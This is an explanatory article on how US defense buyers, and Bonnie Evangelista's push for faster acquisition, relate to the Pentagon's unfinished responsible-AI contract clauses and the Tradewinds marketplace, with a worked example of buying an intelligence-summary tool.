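# Bonnie Evangelista on responsible-AI requirements in defense AI acquisition

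## Who Bonnie Evangelista is and what the Pentagon's AI principles asked of buyers

Bonnie Evangelista is a US federal contracting official who co-founded Tradewinds, a set of services that the Department of Defense (which has more recently called itself the Department of War) uses to buy artificial intelligence, data and digital tools quickly. In 2024 she was acting head of acquisition at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in February 2022 from its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and other units. Her public statements from 2022 to 2024 deal mostly with speed, competition rules and the fear of risk. In those years the CDAO also led the department's work on Responsible AI (RAI), its name for applying five ethical principles to the design, development, deployment and use of AI. The department meant to apply these principles to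 purchasing, among other areas.

Evangelista's background is in general government contracting. She worked at the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration and has held several defense posts since 2018, according to Vincent's *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (2026). Before joining the CDAO, she was deputy product lead for applied cyber technologies in the Army's defensive cyber program, according to her biography in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Bonnie Evangelista, Acting Deputy Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer for Acquisition* (2024). In October 2022, when she wrote *New AI Marketplace Is a Safe Place for Unlearning Common Knowledge*, she was a senior procurement analyst and the manager of Tradewind, as the service was then called. ExecutiveGov's *Bonnie Evangelista* and Cooper's *DOD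 embraces AI bot innovation to modernize contracting process* (2023) also give her title in 2022 and 2023 as "execution lead." By April 2024 she was acting deputy chief digital and AI officer for acquisition, a title that had expanded to "Acquisition & Assurance" in the CDAO's *2024 Tradewinds Year in Review*. In 2025 she helped lead the rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government contracts. By February 2026 she was a senior adviser on acquisition policy in the Pentagon's industrial-base office, according to her speaker biography at AFCEA NOVA, a defense technology association. Her LinkedIn profile, which Vincent cites, lists her in the special-operations policy office from June 2026. In October 2026 Vincent reported, citing unnamed sources, that she was leading procurement in a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems. Pentagon spokespeople had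 not yet answered questions about the role.

### How a defense purchase runs

In a conventional purchase, a program office first decides what it needs and looks at what the market offers. A contracting officer, who has the legal power to commit the government's money, then issues a solicitation, often a request for proposals. It describes the work, the contract terms and the criteria for choosing a winner. Vendors submit proposals, an evaluation team rates them, and the contracting officer awards the contract. The vendor then delivers the product, and the government tests it, accepts it and pays for it. If the product is software, years of updates often follow.

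A buyer who cares about responsible AI has to act early, through the specification, the evaluation criteria or the contract clauses. Under the FAR, evaluators may judge proposals only on the criteria in the solicitation, and a losing bidder can protest if evaluators use others. If the solicitation doesn't mention bias testing, the team cannot mark a vendor down for having done none. Adding a duty after signature means negotiating a change to the contract, and the vendor will usually want money for it.

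A FAR contract includes many prescribed clauses on matters such as cost accounting, intellectual property and termination. An other transaction agreement falls outside most of those rules. Congress created these agreements to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and the department uses them mainly for prototypes, under 10 U.S.C. 4022. The parties negotiate most terms, including who owns the data. The law still calls for competition as far as practicable. If the government awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can move to production with the same vendor without another competition. AFCEA's *Tradewind Gusts for New AI Projects* describes how other transactions were central to Tradewind from its early days under the JAIC.

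This freedom lets a buyer write an unusual testing or shutdown term into an other transaction agreement without reconciling it with pages of standard text. But if the buyer forgets the term, no standard clause covers the omission. FAR contracts were little better in this respect, since the regulation had no standard clause on AI ethics when the CDAO opened in 2022.

### The five principles and what they mean for a vendor

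The Department of Defense adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that had consulted on them for 15 months. The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the official text, in which every principle is a commitment about the department's own staff, conduct or systems, and none mentions vendors. A company takes on a duty only when a buyer turns a principle into a contract term, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the wording and not department policy.

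| Principle | What the department undertook | What a buyer would need from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use proper judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | User training, and a frank account of the product's limits |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | The origin of the training data, and error rates for different groups or conditions |
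| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and its development, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Design records, data histories and access for auditors |
| Reliable | Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life | A stated scope of use, a version the government can test, and notice of updates |
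| Governable | People can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Performance data from the field, and a shutdown or rollback that works there |

Traceability is probably the hardest of these to get from a commercial company. Many AI firms sell user licenses or online subscriptions. *Implementing Responsible AI*, a 2022 George Mason University white paper, says that giving any customer source code, proprietary datasets or software architecture is far outside these firms' normal practice. It recommends that acquisition staff work out what access each project needs and then draft a custom license around it. The advice is sensible, but following it takes time and legal skill, and the burden is heaviest for the newcomers to defense work that Tradewinds was meant to attract.

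### An early attempt in 2020

The JAIC tried writing the principles into a solicitation almost immediately. On May 18, 2020, twelve weeks after the principles took effect, it and the General Services Administration awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $800 million task order for AI to support warfighting operations. Nand Mulchandani, then the JAIC's chief technology officer, said at an online event that month that his team had tried embedding "those ethics policies, into the actual RFP that we send out", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He thought this was one of the first times the department had done so, and described a "huge internal debate" about how to apply the principles in code.

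The case shows that a buyer could put ethics language into a large AI purchase without waiting for department-wide clauses. It is unclear how much that language required, because Mulchandani's reported remarks include neither its wording nor how much it counted in choosing the winner. Mulchandani made the remarks nine days after the award, too early to tell whether the language changed what Booz Allen delivered.

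The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began building the principles into its prototype projects in March 2020 and published guidelines drawn from that work in November 2021, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. The CDAO later drew on those guidelines for its own toolkit.

### The clauses promised in the 2022 Pathway

In June 2022 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the RAI Pathway), a 47-page plan for carrying out the principles. It contains 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, under six headings: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the wider RAI ecosystem and the workforce. Each task has a responsible office and an estimated timeframe.

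Under the acquisition heading, the CDAO was to develop an acquisition toolkit together with two senior Pentagon offices, those of the under secretaries for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment. The toolkit was to contain criteria for evaluating products, guidance on how industry could meet the principles, and standard contract language. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's long-awaited 'Responsible AI' pathway highlights flexibility, 'trust'* quotes the passage, which lists clauses on five subjects:

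- independent testing and evaluation of the product by the government;
- immediate remedies when the department cannot use a vendor's product in accordance with the principles;
- training and documentation from the vendor;
- monitoring of the product's performance;
- data deliverables and data rights.

These clauses would have turned most of the principles into duties a buyer could enforce. Independent testing supports reliability, since the government would not have to depend on the vendor's results. Documentation and data rights support traceability, and training helps staff exercise the judgment that the responsible principle calls for. Monitoring would show when a fielded system began to behave differently. The remedies clause is the broadest because it ties a vendor's obligations directly to the principles. A buyer could invoke it over a product that met its technical specification but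 could not be used responsibly. No clause specifically addresses bias, so a buyer worried about the equitable principle would have had to rely on testing and access to data.

For requirements validation, the stage at which the military confirms what it needs before buying, the CDAO was to build a repository of common AI uses, mission areas and system designs for others to reuse. It was to work with the Joint Staff, the military departments and the Pentagon's office for privacy, civil liberties and transparency. A program office writing its first AI requirement could then have started from an existing example.

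The RAI leads in each part of the department had six months to report any serious barriers to meeting the RAI requirements, and a year to send the CDAO their best practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*. The Pathway also warns that RAI would not succeed through "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements". This is in slight tension with a promise of standard clauses, though the two are compatible if buyers can adapt the clauses to the risk of each purchase.

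### What the 2023 toolkit delivered

In June 2023, a year after the Pathway, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no concrete plan or timeline for producing it. The reorganization had caused some of the delay, since work on such guidance paused when the department created the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023). Parts of the department had meanwhile written their own material, such as DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *AI Acquisition Guidebook* (2022), which introduces program managers to contract strategy, testing and delivery. GAO also found that several Tradewind resources stressed intellectual property and data rights, which overlap with one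 of the five promised clauses.

The CDAO released its RAI Toolkit on November 14, 2023. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) presents it as a key deliverable of the Pathway. The toolkit is an online set of questions that covers an AI project from conception to retirement and directs users to more than 70 tools for assessing or reducing risk. Project teams write down risks as short "statements of concern" and revisit them during the project. Use of the toolkit was voluntary, according to the department's press release as summarized in Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon's CDAO Issues Toolkit on Responsible AI Best Practices*.

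The toolkit, released almost seventeen months after the Pathway, did not include the standard contract clauses. Its executive summary, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, described the release as a "Minimum Viable Product", meaning a first working version. The RAI team still planned to add other items "in the near future", including an "acquisition toolkit with standardized contract language".

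Buyers did get a checklist that touches on most of the same subjects. The acquisition questions in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* cover data rights fairly well. A project team considers whether its requirements address usage rights, access to data pipelines and access for auditing the model. The buyer and the vendor should both have budgeted for training, documentation and continuous monitoring. The checklist covers remedies less fully. The team considers whether it has agreed with the supplier on who is responsible and accountable if something goes wrong, but not on what the supplier must then do. Testing and routine auditing are also budget items, but the acquisition questions don't mention the government's right to test independently.

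A program manager who finds a gap using a checklist still has to draft a contract term, persuade a contracting officer and a lawyer to accept it, and negotiate it with the vendor. With a standard clause, much of that work is done before the purchase begins. This matters most to a buyer in a hurry, who can also ignore a voluntary toolkit.

It is unclear whether the RAI team ever finished the clauses. The department told GAO that it planned to issue a formal instruction on AI acquisition by September 2024. GAO's website still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026, but the status note dated from around the start of 2024, so the listing is weak evidence that nothing had happened since.

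### Who was responsible for this work

Diane Staheli, the CDAO's RAI chief, led implementation of the Pathway. Jane Pinelis ran the AI assurance directorate, which oversaw the RAI and testing divisions. Acquisition was a separate part of the office, headed in 2022 by Sharothi Pikar, whose appointment that March is listed in CDAO's *News / Media*. Evangelista was then managing Tradewind, and she is not among the people publicly named as leading the RAI work.

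The toolkit came from a department-wide working council, the RAI division and outside experts, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). Matthew Johnson, its chief architect, was also acting chief of Responsible AI by February 2024, when he presented the work in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024). The RAI team's list of future work also included the unfinished contract language.

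Evangelista later became acting deputy for acquisition and assurance. In that role she may have had authority over the RAI division, if it was still part of the assurance side as it had been in 2022. But in April 2024, five months after the toolkit's release, her title covered only acquisition, so the later role doesn't justify crediting her with the Pathway or the toolkit. It does raise the question of what she did about the missing clauses once she held it.

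## Her case for faster buying and what it says about safeguards

In her two 2022 articles and her 2026 essay, Evangelista argues that the Department of Defense buys technology too slowly, and that fear is a large part of the reason. She does not mention the missing contract clauses or the AI Ethical Principles in them, so readers have to infer her view of safeguards from what she wrote about security approvals, intellectual property, legal review and paperwork.

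### Why she thinks buying is slow

Software can become obsolete before the government finishes buying it, leaving soldiers without it. In *The Greatest Threat to Acquisition Transformation Is Fear*, Evangelista (2026) recalled that the Army's defensive cyber program, where she worked from 2018, could not get software to its cyber protection brigades fast enough. Her team built a faster process, which she says took a mobile kit of hardware and software from concept to fielded production in nine months and sped up delivery by five years.

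She believes officials already have the legal power to work this way. In ACT-IAC's *Acquisition Alchemy*, a podcast recording of a panel from around late 2025, she gave an example from her time as a contracting officer at the Transportation Security Administration. Agency policy had led her to think that other transaction agreements were only for research and similar work, but the statute contained no such limit. She advised knowing the rules better than anyone else and reading the law itself.

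Fear explains why so few people do this. An official who tries an unfamiliar method risks a bid protest, an audit or a poor performance review, while the manager of a slow project faces almost no consequences. It is therefore rational to choose the slow route, even for someone who badly wants soldiers to have the product. When Evangelista trained acquisition staff to use Tradewinds, they most often objected that their boss would say no or that "legal will say no", and some people told her she would go to jail.

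This is a good explanation of why thirty years of reform changed so little, and it doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or incompetent, but the evidence for it is weaker. Evangelista cites a GAO finding that the average time to field a major defense program rose from about eight years to more than 11. Major programs include ships, aircraft and missiles, which run late for many reasons, so the figure shows that the system is slow but not that fear is the cause. It is also of little use for judging how commercial AI software is bought.

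### What she asked officials to let go of

Evangelista made her bluntest statement on safeguards in a December 2022 commentary for C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site. She asked who in government was willing to "let go" of cybersecurity policies that shut out new technology in pursuit of a "no-risk" authority to operate, intellectual property positions that conflict with commercial products, and box-ticking to comply with "a policy no one even understands". She did not list AI ethics rules, although Hicks had signed the RAI Pathway six months earlier.

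The authority to operate, the formal security approval that software needs before it runs on a government network, is a safeguard. It overlaps with the reliable principle, which covers security and testing. A senior official reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it, so the approval does not require zero risk. Evangelista objected to the habit of refusing to accept any risk, and a buyer could drop that habit and keep the security review. The approval becomes a formality when a team has to reassemble the same evidence for a product that another office has already examined.

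Her complaint comes closest to the department's RAI plans on intellectual property. A demand to own a company's source code can be mere habit, but the clauses the Pathway promised included data rights. The solution is to separate ownership from access. The CDAO later did something like this with Open DAGIR, its approach to combining commercial applications with government data. Vendors keep their intellectual property and the government keeps its data rights, according to slides in National VIP's *Session 4 Emerging Trends*. This protects the department's own data, but it doesn't necessarily let an auditor see how a vendor trained its model.

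Evangelista's complaint about ticking boxes is hard to assess because she did not identify the policy. Someone who fills in a form without understanding it is completing a formality, but the form may still help an auditor who needs the record two years later. If officials don't understand a rule, the remedy could be to explain it better.

Her later advice to read the statute would help a buyer sort legal duties from custom. But a buyer who kept only what the statute requires could drop most of the five responsible-AI principles, because they are department policy. Evangelista did not suggest doing so, and her example concerned a limit on a contracting method, not a protection for the people a product affects.

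### Ethics and compliance in her other statements

Evangelista had made a gentler version of the argument two months before the commentary, in her October 2022 column for contracting professionals. She wrote that widely accepted "common knowledge" may have limited officials to what others had done before. They needed to "unlearn" some of it by asking why a barrier existed and then running small pilots to test another approach. She described an Army colleague with more than 20 years' experience who kept looking for rules to follow. "Forget everything you know," she told him, and he went on to help develop a new way of buying for the cyber program.

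The column contains one reference to ethics. Tradewind's goal, she wrote, was to award prototype agreements in 30 to 60 days or less so that the department could "quickly, repeatedly, and ethically put AI technologies into use". She did not say what would make the use ethical, who would check or when. She was more specific about competition law, where a violation would make a purchase unlawful. She listed the statutes and regulations the marketplace had to satisfy and said her team was "extremely intentional" about conforming to them.

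Small pilots are also a kind of safeguard, since they limit the damage if an idea fails. But Evangelista's pilots tested ways of buying, and a contract that goes through smoothly in 40 days can still deliver a model that works badly for some of its users.

In a 2023 podcast interview, Second Front's *Pioneering the Path to Quicker Deals with Bonnie Evangelista*, she said conventional contracting "has its place" but was not working for emerging technology. She wanted companies to show the government something meaningful before it invested. This required the government to know a good deal, and "in a lot of cases, we're lacking that", according to the quotations in the show notes. That lack of knowledge strengthens the case for checks, because buyers who know little about AI are the most likely to need a vendor's documentation and independent test results.

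Her clearest reported support for balancing innovation and compliance comes from a 2024 radio interview with Michael Keegan. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Insights from Bonnie Evangelista, Acting Chief Digital and AI Officer for Acquisition* (2024), Keegan's post about the conversation, describes her as emphasizing this balance so that new technologies are secure and reliable while the department adopts them quickly. The wording is Keegan's, and neither the post nor the program's page, IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Accelerating Tech Procurement in DOD* (2024), includes a transcript. "Reliable" is also the name of one of the five principles, but Keegan does not mention the principles, and the word is too common to show that Evangelista had them in mind.

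By September 2024, the average marketplace purchase took 51 days to reach a contract, according to CDAO's year-end review. That is within the range Evangelista had set for prototype agreements two years earlier. In her foreword, she promised to continue "removing red tape" but did not say which requirements she would keep.

### Whether early checks cost time or save it

Evangelista wanted to speed up buying by removing steps before a purchase. The RAI Pathway would instead add steps at that stage, arguing that assessing ethical risks early builds trust in a system, and that commanders and operators adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

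The Pathway's warning against rigid, uniform requirements is consistent with Evangelista's articles. Both would allow a low-risk office tool to move faster than a system that helps choose targets. They differ on what happens when a buyer adds a check before signing a contract.

In Evangelista's account, every extra reviewer can say no and has little reason to say yes. The added review is certain to cause delay, and soldiers are the ones who wait. The case for early checks depends on how much harder a problem is to fix later. If a buyer learns before the award that a vendor won't share performance data, the buyer can change the requirement or choose another company. If the buyer learns this after the award, the department may have a product that nobody is allowed to use.

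Neither side has published figures that show whether early checks save time overall. The 51-day average covers only the time until the contract is signed, so it includes the time an early check takes but not any time it saves later, during testing, security approval or use. Evangelista's Army example uses a better measure, the time from concept to fielded production, but it concerned cyber equipment, and she did not say what checks the team kept or dropped. A fair test would compare similar AI purchases with and without early assessment, and count the days until people were actually using each product.

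The Defense Innovation Unit exists to speed up the adoption of commercial technology, and it described its work on the ethical principles as part of that mission. This suggests that at least one fast buyer considered speed and the principles compatible, but it doesn't show that the checks saved time.

The answer probably depends on the check. Asking about data rights or the intended use takes little time and can prevent a costly failure, so it probably belongs before the award. Long reviews that repeat another office's work probably take more time than they save, as Evangelista says. Some testing can wait until a pilot, as long as the contract already gives the government the right to do it.

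Evangelista later praised a safeguard of this sort in her 2026 essay, the continuous authority to operate used by Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. She credited Kessel Run with the first meaningful attempt to improve cybersecurity practice with speed in mind. With a continuous authority to operate, officials approve a team's way of building and monitoring software, and the team can then release updates without seeking a new approval each time. Security checks happen during the work instead of holding it up at the end. This position is more precise than her 2022 call to let go of "no-risk" approvals, and it is close to the Pathway's idea of managing risk throughout a product's life.

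### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Evangelista's diagnosis stayed much the same after she left the CDAO. The description of the podcast episode *Solving the Pentagon's Acquisition Puzzle* (Evangelista and Evans, 2025) refers to a mismatch between the agile buying the Pentagon says it wants and the bureaucratic reality. At the late-2025 panel, she called the old practice of planning to avoid all failure "not wrong", but said it no longer worked. She also offered a rule of thumb for trying something new: "as long as no one's saying no, just keep going". She said it worked about eight times in ten and admitted that this was a "gray space". She added that people could brief their boss and change course if someone objected.

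That rule suits a contracting method the law already permits. It is riskier for ethical questions, because the people who might object to an AI system often don't know a purchase is under way, and a buyer can't take an RAI specialist's silence as approval if nobody consulted the specialist.

In 2022 Evangelista mostly asked individuals to be brave and unlearn old habits, but by February 2026 she was asking leaders to change what the system rewards. Her Army process had collapsed once the few people behind it moved on or burned out, although the law and the authorities had not changed. In a talk to AFCEA NOVA that February, reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Leaders Must Give ‘Top Cover’ for Risk-Taking, DOW Official Says*, she blamed a "frozen middle" of middle managers who fear failure. She wanted leaders to give "top cover" to staff whose experiments fail, and said she had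 asked leaders, "what are you going to do when someone fails?"

In her essay, she proposes that promotions reward measurable delivery speed, that managers give written justifications for delays, and that senior leaders take more of the blame when a risk they approved goes wrong. She also writes that she is not arguing against "oversight writ large", a qualification missing from the 2022 commentary.

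Evangelista wrote in the essay that she left the CDAO because she had gained a reputation for being "reckless" and "working around policy". She saw this as the usual punishment for people who go first. She did not say which decisions led to that reputation, so it is unclear whether her critics were worried about security, competition, AI ethics or their own positions.

By then the department's leaders had adopted much of her language about risk. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Evangelista doubted that such statements would be enough. She told the AFCEA NOVA audience that behavior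 lower down "will not change just because the words on the page changed".

### What this implies for responsible-AI clauses

Evangelista did not apply that last claim to responsible AI, so applying it here is an inference. It has mixed implications for the standard clauses that the Pathway promised.

Officials would probably leave out an optional clause, because it takes time to negotiate and they have little reason to include it when their bosses want a quick award. They would be more likely to include a mandatory clause because, as Evangelista would recognize, contracting officers who fear an audit tend to copy the required text. But a testing clause doesn't ensure that the product is tested. Someone still has to schedule the test, read the results and perhaps delay delivery, and if the department rewards only speed, that person will be worse off for doing the job well.

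The wording still matters because a contract clause, unlike a memo, binds the vendor. The Pentagon's leaders evidently think standard language is worth having. In their January 2026 AI strategy, they called for "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). They also recast "responsible AI" under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism". The department was using the kind of tool the Pathway had proposed, but to secure its own freedom to use a product rather than to set conditions on that use. Evangelista's essay and her reported talk, both from February 2026, do not discuss this part of the strategy.

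Her incentive argument also applies to the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. She says officials tolerate delay because it is hard to see and its effects fall on other people. The same is often true of the harm from an undertested AI system. The buyer gets credit for a fast award, and the errors appear months later in someone else's unit. Rewarding delivery speed alone could make this worse, and one of her proposals comes close to doing that.

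Her proposal to hold senior leaders accountable for the risks they approve would give them a reason to ask what those risks are. She also proposes protecting people whose "good-faith" experiments fail, which would require the department to distinguish them from people who were careless. A short record of what the team tested, what it found and who accepted the remaining risk would let it do so. The RAI Toolkit calls for project teams to keep much the same record.

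## Where responsible-AI requirements can enter a Tradewinds purchase

The Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace is a catalogue of short videos in which companies pitch AI, data and digital products to defense buyers. The CDAO runs one continuous competition for places in the catalogue, and each buyer later negotiates its own contract with the company it chooses. Most opportunities to add a responsible-AI requirement therefore come after a company has won its place.

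### From pitch video to contract

The process begins with a general solicitation, an open call that describes broad areas of interest instead of one unit's needs. The CDAO posted the call on October 26, 2022, according to the revision history in its *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace* (2022), and opened the marketplace on November 1.

A vendor answers the call with a video of up to five minutes. Each month, a panel of experts from government, industry and academia assesses the new videos against published criteria and recommends ratings. A government official makes the final decision. Products rated "awardable" go into the catalogue. Vendors whose products are not rated awardable receive the panel's comments and can submit again.

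Evangelista wrote in her October 2022 column that her team wanted to assess products this way because technical experts had spent too much time in Tradewind's first year on large white-paper reviews, looking for the one or two ideas that interested a customer.

CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Customer Handbook* (2024) divides the buyer's part of the process into nine steps:

1. View products and talk to vendors.
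2. Vet the vendor.
3. Select a product.
4. Ask the buyer's own contracting office for support.
5. Request the panel's assessment and the marketplace's acquisition guide.
6. Define the scope, deliverables, terms and special requirements.
7. Request a price and analyze it.
8. Negotiate and award the contract.
9. Report the award.

*Acquisition Ecosystem Building*, a set of slides by Nichols and Evangelista, describes the government at the end of this process as ready to "Click and Collect". Little competition work remains at that point, but a buyer who takes the phrase literally would skip the steps where safeguards belong.

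### What "awardable" means in law

A federal buyer must normally hold a competition or justify in writing why it did not. The open call counts as the competition. The CDAO publicly announced what it was looking for, published the criteria and their weights, had experts assess each submission and kept written evaluations. Its *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Customer Handbook* (2023) matches these features to the rules for research contracts, commercial purchases and other transaction agreements. A buyer can therefore go straight to the chosen vendor without writing a sole-source justification, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Defense Department's Updated Procurement Process Allows Quicker Access*.

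The buyer must still meet the legal requirements that the price be fair and reasonable and that a prototype agreement actually be for a prototype that serves a military purpose.

The rating does not certify that a product is safe. In the August 2024 handbook, the CDAO tells buyers that the marketplace process does not replace their own requirements on security, export control, foreign ownership or authority to operate. The buyer's organization and its contracting office must meet those requirements. The AI Ethical Principles are not on the list, although its catch-all for other "effort-specific requirements" is broad enough to include them. The handbook also mentions a "responsibility determination", but this is a contracting check that a company is fit to do business with the government and is unrelated to responsible AI.

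The CDAO published this handbook while Evangelista was its acting head of acquisition. The handbook lists no individual author, so it is evidence of her office's policy and not of her own views.

Publicity about the marketplace makes the rating easy to misread. Tradewinds' *Your Marketplace for AI/ML, Digital and Data Analytics Solutions* describes the products as "assessed and vetted through competitive procedures". A contracting officer would probably take this to refer to competition law, but a program manager could take "vetted" to mean someone had tested the software. Vendors have a reason to encourage the second reading. When RTI International, a research institute, announced its awardable status, it said the designation "affirms RTI's readiness" to deliver advanced AI for defense missions.

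### What the panel scores

Evangelista's 2022 column mentions "predetermined criteria" but does not list them. The August 2023 handbook from the CDAO gives the full set:

| Criterion | Weight | What the panel judged |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5% | How quickly the video conveyed the product's use and value |
| Problem | 10% | How well the vendor defined the problem |
| Solution description | 10% | The product, its benefits and what made it distinctive |
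| Defense value | 30% | Improvement on existing technology, breadth of impact and advantage over competitors |
| Technology viability | 35% | Scientific basis, use of proven technology and the case against alternatives |
| Innovation maturity | 0% | How close the product was to operational use |
| Pitch quality | 10% | Clarity, and the data supporting the vendor's claims |

None of the criteria concerns ethics, bias, test results or documentation of how a vendor built its model. "Data quality" in the pitch score means the evidence offered in the video, not the product's training data. Maturity comes closest to testing, because the higher levels on the department's readiness scale require demonstrations in realistic conditions, but it carried no weight.

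Technology viability has some bearing on the reliable principle, since a product with sound science and proven components is more likely to work. But the panel judges a vendor's argument and, at most, a demonstration the vendor filmed, so a product could score highly and still fail on a buyer's data.

The criteria had changed by September 2025, but the gap remained. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) gives 15% of the score to the problem, 40% to the solution, 35% to its advance on current technology and 10% to the vendor's business model. The best rating for the solution requires a "robust strategy for managing technical risks", which could include some safety risks, but the accompanying instructions concern the other technology a product depends on. According to a CDAO notice (2026), another revision of the call took effect on May 1, 2026.

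Elsewhere in the marketplace, responsible AI appeared as a type of product to buy. Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024* lists "Supporting Responsible AI Practices" and a similar category among the areas in which it sought products. Companies could use these categories to offer products such as bias-testing tools, but the categories required nothing of a company selling a targeting system. The September 2025 call dropped both categories but still invited tools for testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and compliance.

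### Scale and speed

CDAO's *Acquisition*, a set of slides for a 2023 industry event, gave the marketplace's timeline to award as "30 days+". One Air Force purchase from Palantir took 37 days, compared with the 51-day average.

By September 2024, vendors had submitted 967 products and the CDAO had rated 395 of them (about 41%) awardable. The year's awards exceeded $200 million, according to Tradewinds, and 88% went to "non-traditional" vendors, broadly companies without recent defense contracts under the full federal cost-accounting rules. The review describes two of its figures inconsistently. Evangelista's foreword refers to 967 vendors and 32 contracts, while the summary refers to 967 submissions and 32 organizations making awards. The summary is probably right about the submissions, because Tradewinds later counted submissions too. As of November 2025, Tradewinds reported 2,384 submissions,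 836 awardable products, $2.01 billion in contracts and 125 participating defense organizations.

These figures show that many buyers used the marketplace and that contracting was quick, but not how well the products performed. Through Tradewinds, the CDAO also spent ten months comparing five companies' AI development platforms on the same data and computing resources. All five met its testing requirements and are in the marketplace. The exercise shows that the office could organize serious government testing, but an awardable rating did not require it.

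### A worked purchase

Suppose an Army intelligence unit wants to buy an awardable tool that uses a language model to condense several hundred intelligence reports a day into one page for the commander. A small error could be dangerous. If the tool drops the word "unconfirmed", the commander would read a rumor as fact. The unit's program manager runs the purchase, and a contracting officer will sign a prototype other transaction agreement. The marketplace panel has never seen the tool work on the unit's reports, since all videos must be unclassified.

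The RAI Pathway promised standard clauses on five subjects. Without them, the unit has to write its own.

**Independent testing.** The program manager can ask for a demonstration on unclassified samples at step 1, but the right to test should be written into the scope at step 6. The agreement should let a government team test the version the unit will use, on real reports, and should make payment depend on the results. If the unit has no testers, it may be able to hire some through the CDAO's purchasing agreement for test and evaluation services. The program manager has to raise the need for testing, because a contracting officer is unlikely to know to check for missing caveats.

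The sample agreement in the 2023 handbook would help only a little. Its example milestone pays a vendor $100,000 for a test and evaluation plan delivered within 30 days of the award. The vendor earns the money if the plan is complete and on time, whatever the tests later find. If nobody asks for more, the unit may have to rely on the vendor's own results.

**Immediate remedies.** At step 6, the program manager defines what counts as a failure, such as more than one missing caveat in 200 summaries. At step 8, the contracting officer and a lawyer negotiate what the vendor must do after a failure, which might be to restore an earlier version within a day or forgo its fees until it fixes the problem. Without such a term, the unit may have to keep paying for the tool even if it stops using it, and the vendor can treat the repair as extra work.

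The program manager should ask about training and documentation at step 2, while it is still easy to choose another product, and then list them as deliverables at step 6. The vendor might disclose, for example, that it developed the tool on news articles, which, unlike intelligence reports, rarely grade the reliability of their sources. Analysts who know this will check the caveats themselves instead of assuming that a fluent summary is complete.

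**Performance monitoring** has to be in the scope before step 7, because a vendor can't price work that the unit hasn't described. On a classified network the vendor may be unable to see the tool's output, so the program manager would also need the unit to agree to keep logs and check a sample of summaries each month. If nobody arranges this, a software update could make the tool worse without anyone noticing.

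Monitoring matters more when a contract lets the product change. Jeremie Harris, chief executive of Gladstone AI, wrote in the 2024 review that Tradewinds had let his company build five generative AI applications for the Air Force and discard the first two within a few months. This is a sensible way to develop software, but an assessment made when the contract is signed may soon be out of date. The intelligence unit could require a new check whenever the tool's purpose changes.

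**Data deliverables and rights.** The sample agreement includes a table for recording who owns each item and what license the government receives. The program manager would need to list the usage logs, test results and analysts' corrections at step 6, and the contracting officer would negotiate the rights at step 8. The CDAO advertises "fully negotiable" data rights to vendors, so the unit can't assume the negotiation will start from favorable terms. If the unit leaves these items out, it may not be able to give its logs to an outside tester or use its corrections to evaluate a competing product.

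An omission can also carry over into production. The parties decide what counts as a successful prototype, and a successful prototype can go straight into production. If the unit defines success as on-time delivery, a tool that drops caveats could qualify. The unit can try to add the missing terms to the production contract, but by then the analysts depend on the tool and the vendor has less reason to agree.

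A buyer could complete the paperwork without noticing these gaps. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Acquisition Guide* (October 2025), written for contracting officers, includes a checklist for purchase orders, the simplest kind of marketplace contract. The checklist covers market research, scope, funding and price, but has no item on AI testing or ethics. According to the guide, many contracting officers have settled scope and price with the vendor by email. This is quick and legitimate, but the outcome then depends heavily on what the buyer thinks to ask.

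### Who should set the requirements

The intelligence unit could have put its concerns into the competition by running a "Special Topic", a separate call within the marketplace in which a buyer adds technical requirements that vendors must address and assessors must judge. It could have required every vendor to report in its video how often its tool drops a caveat. But the 2024 handbook makes the buyer responsible for writing the additional language, finding expert assessors and naming an official to approve the results. A unit without AI expertise would struggle to do this.

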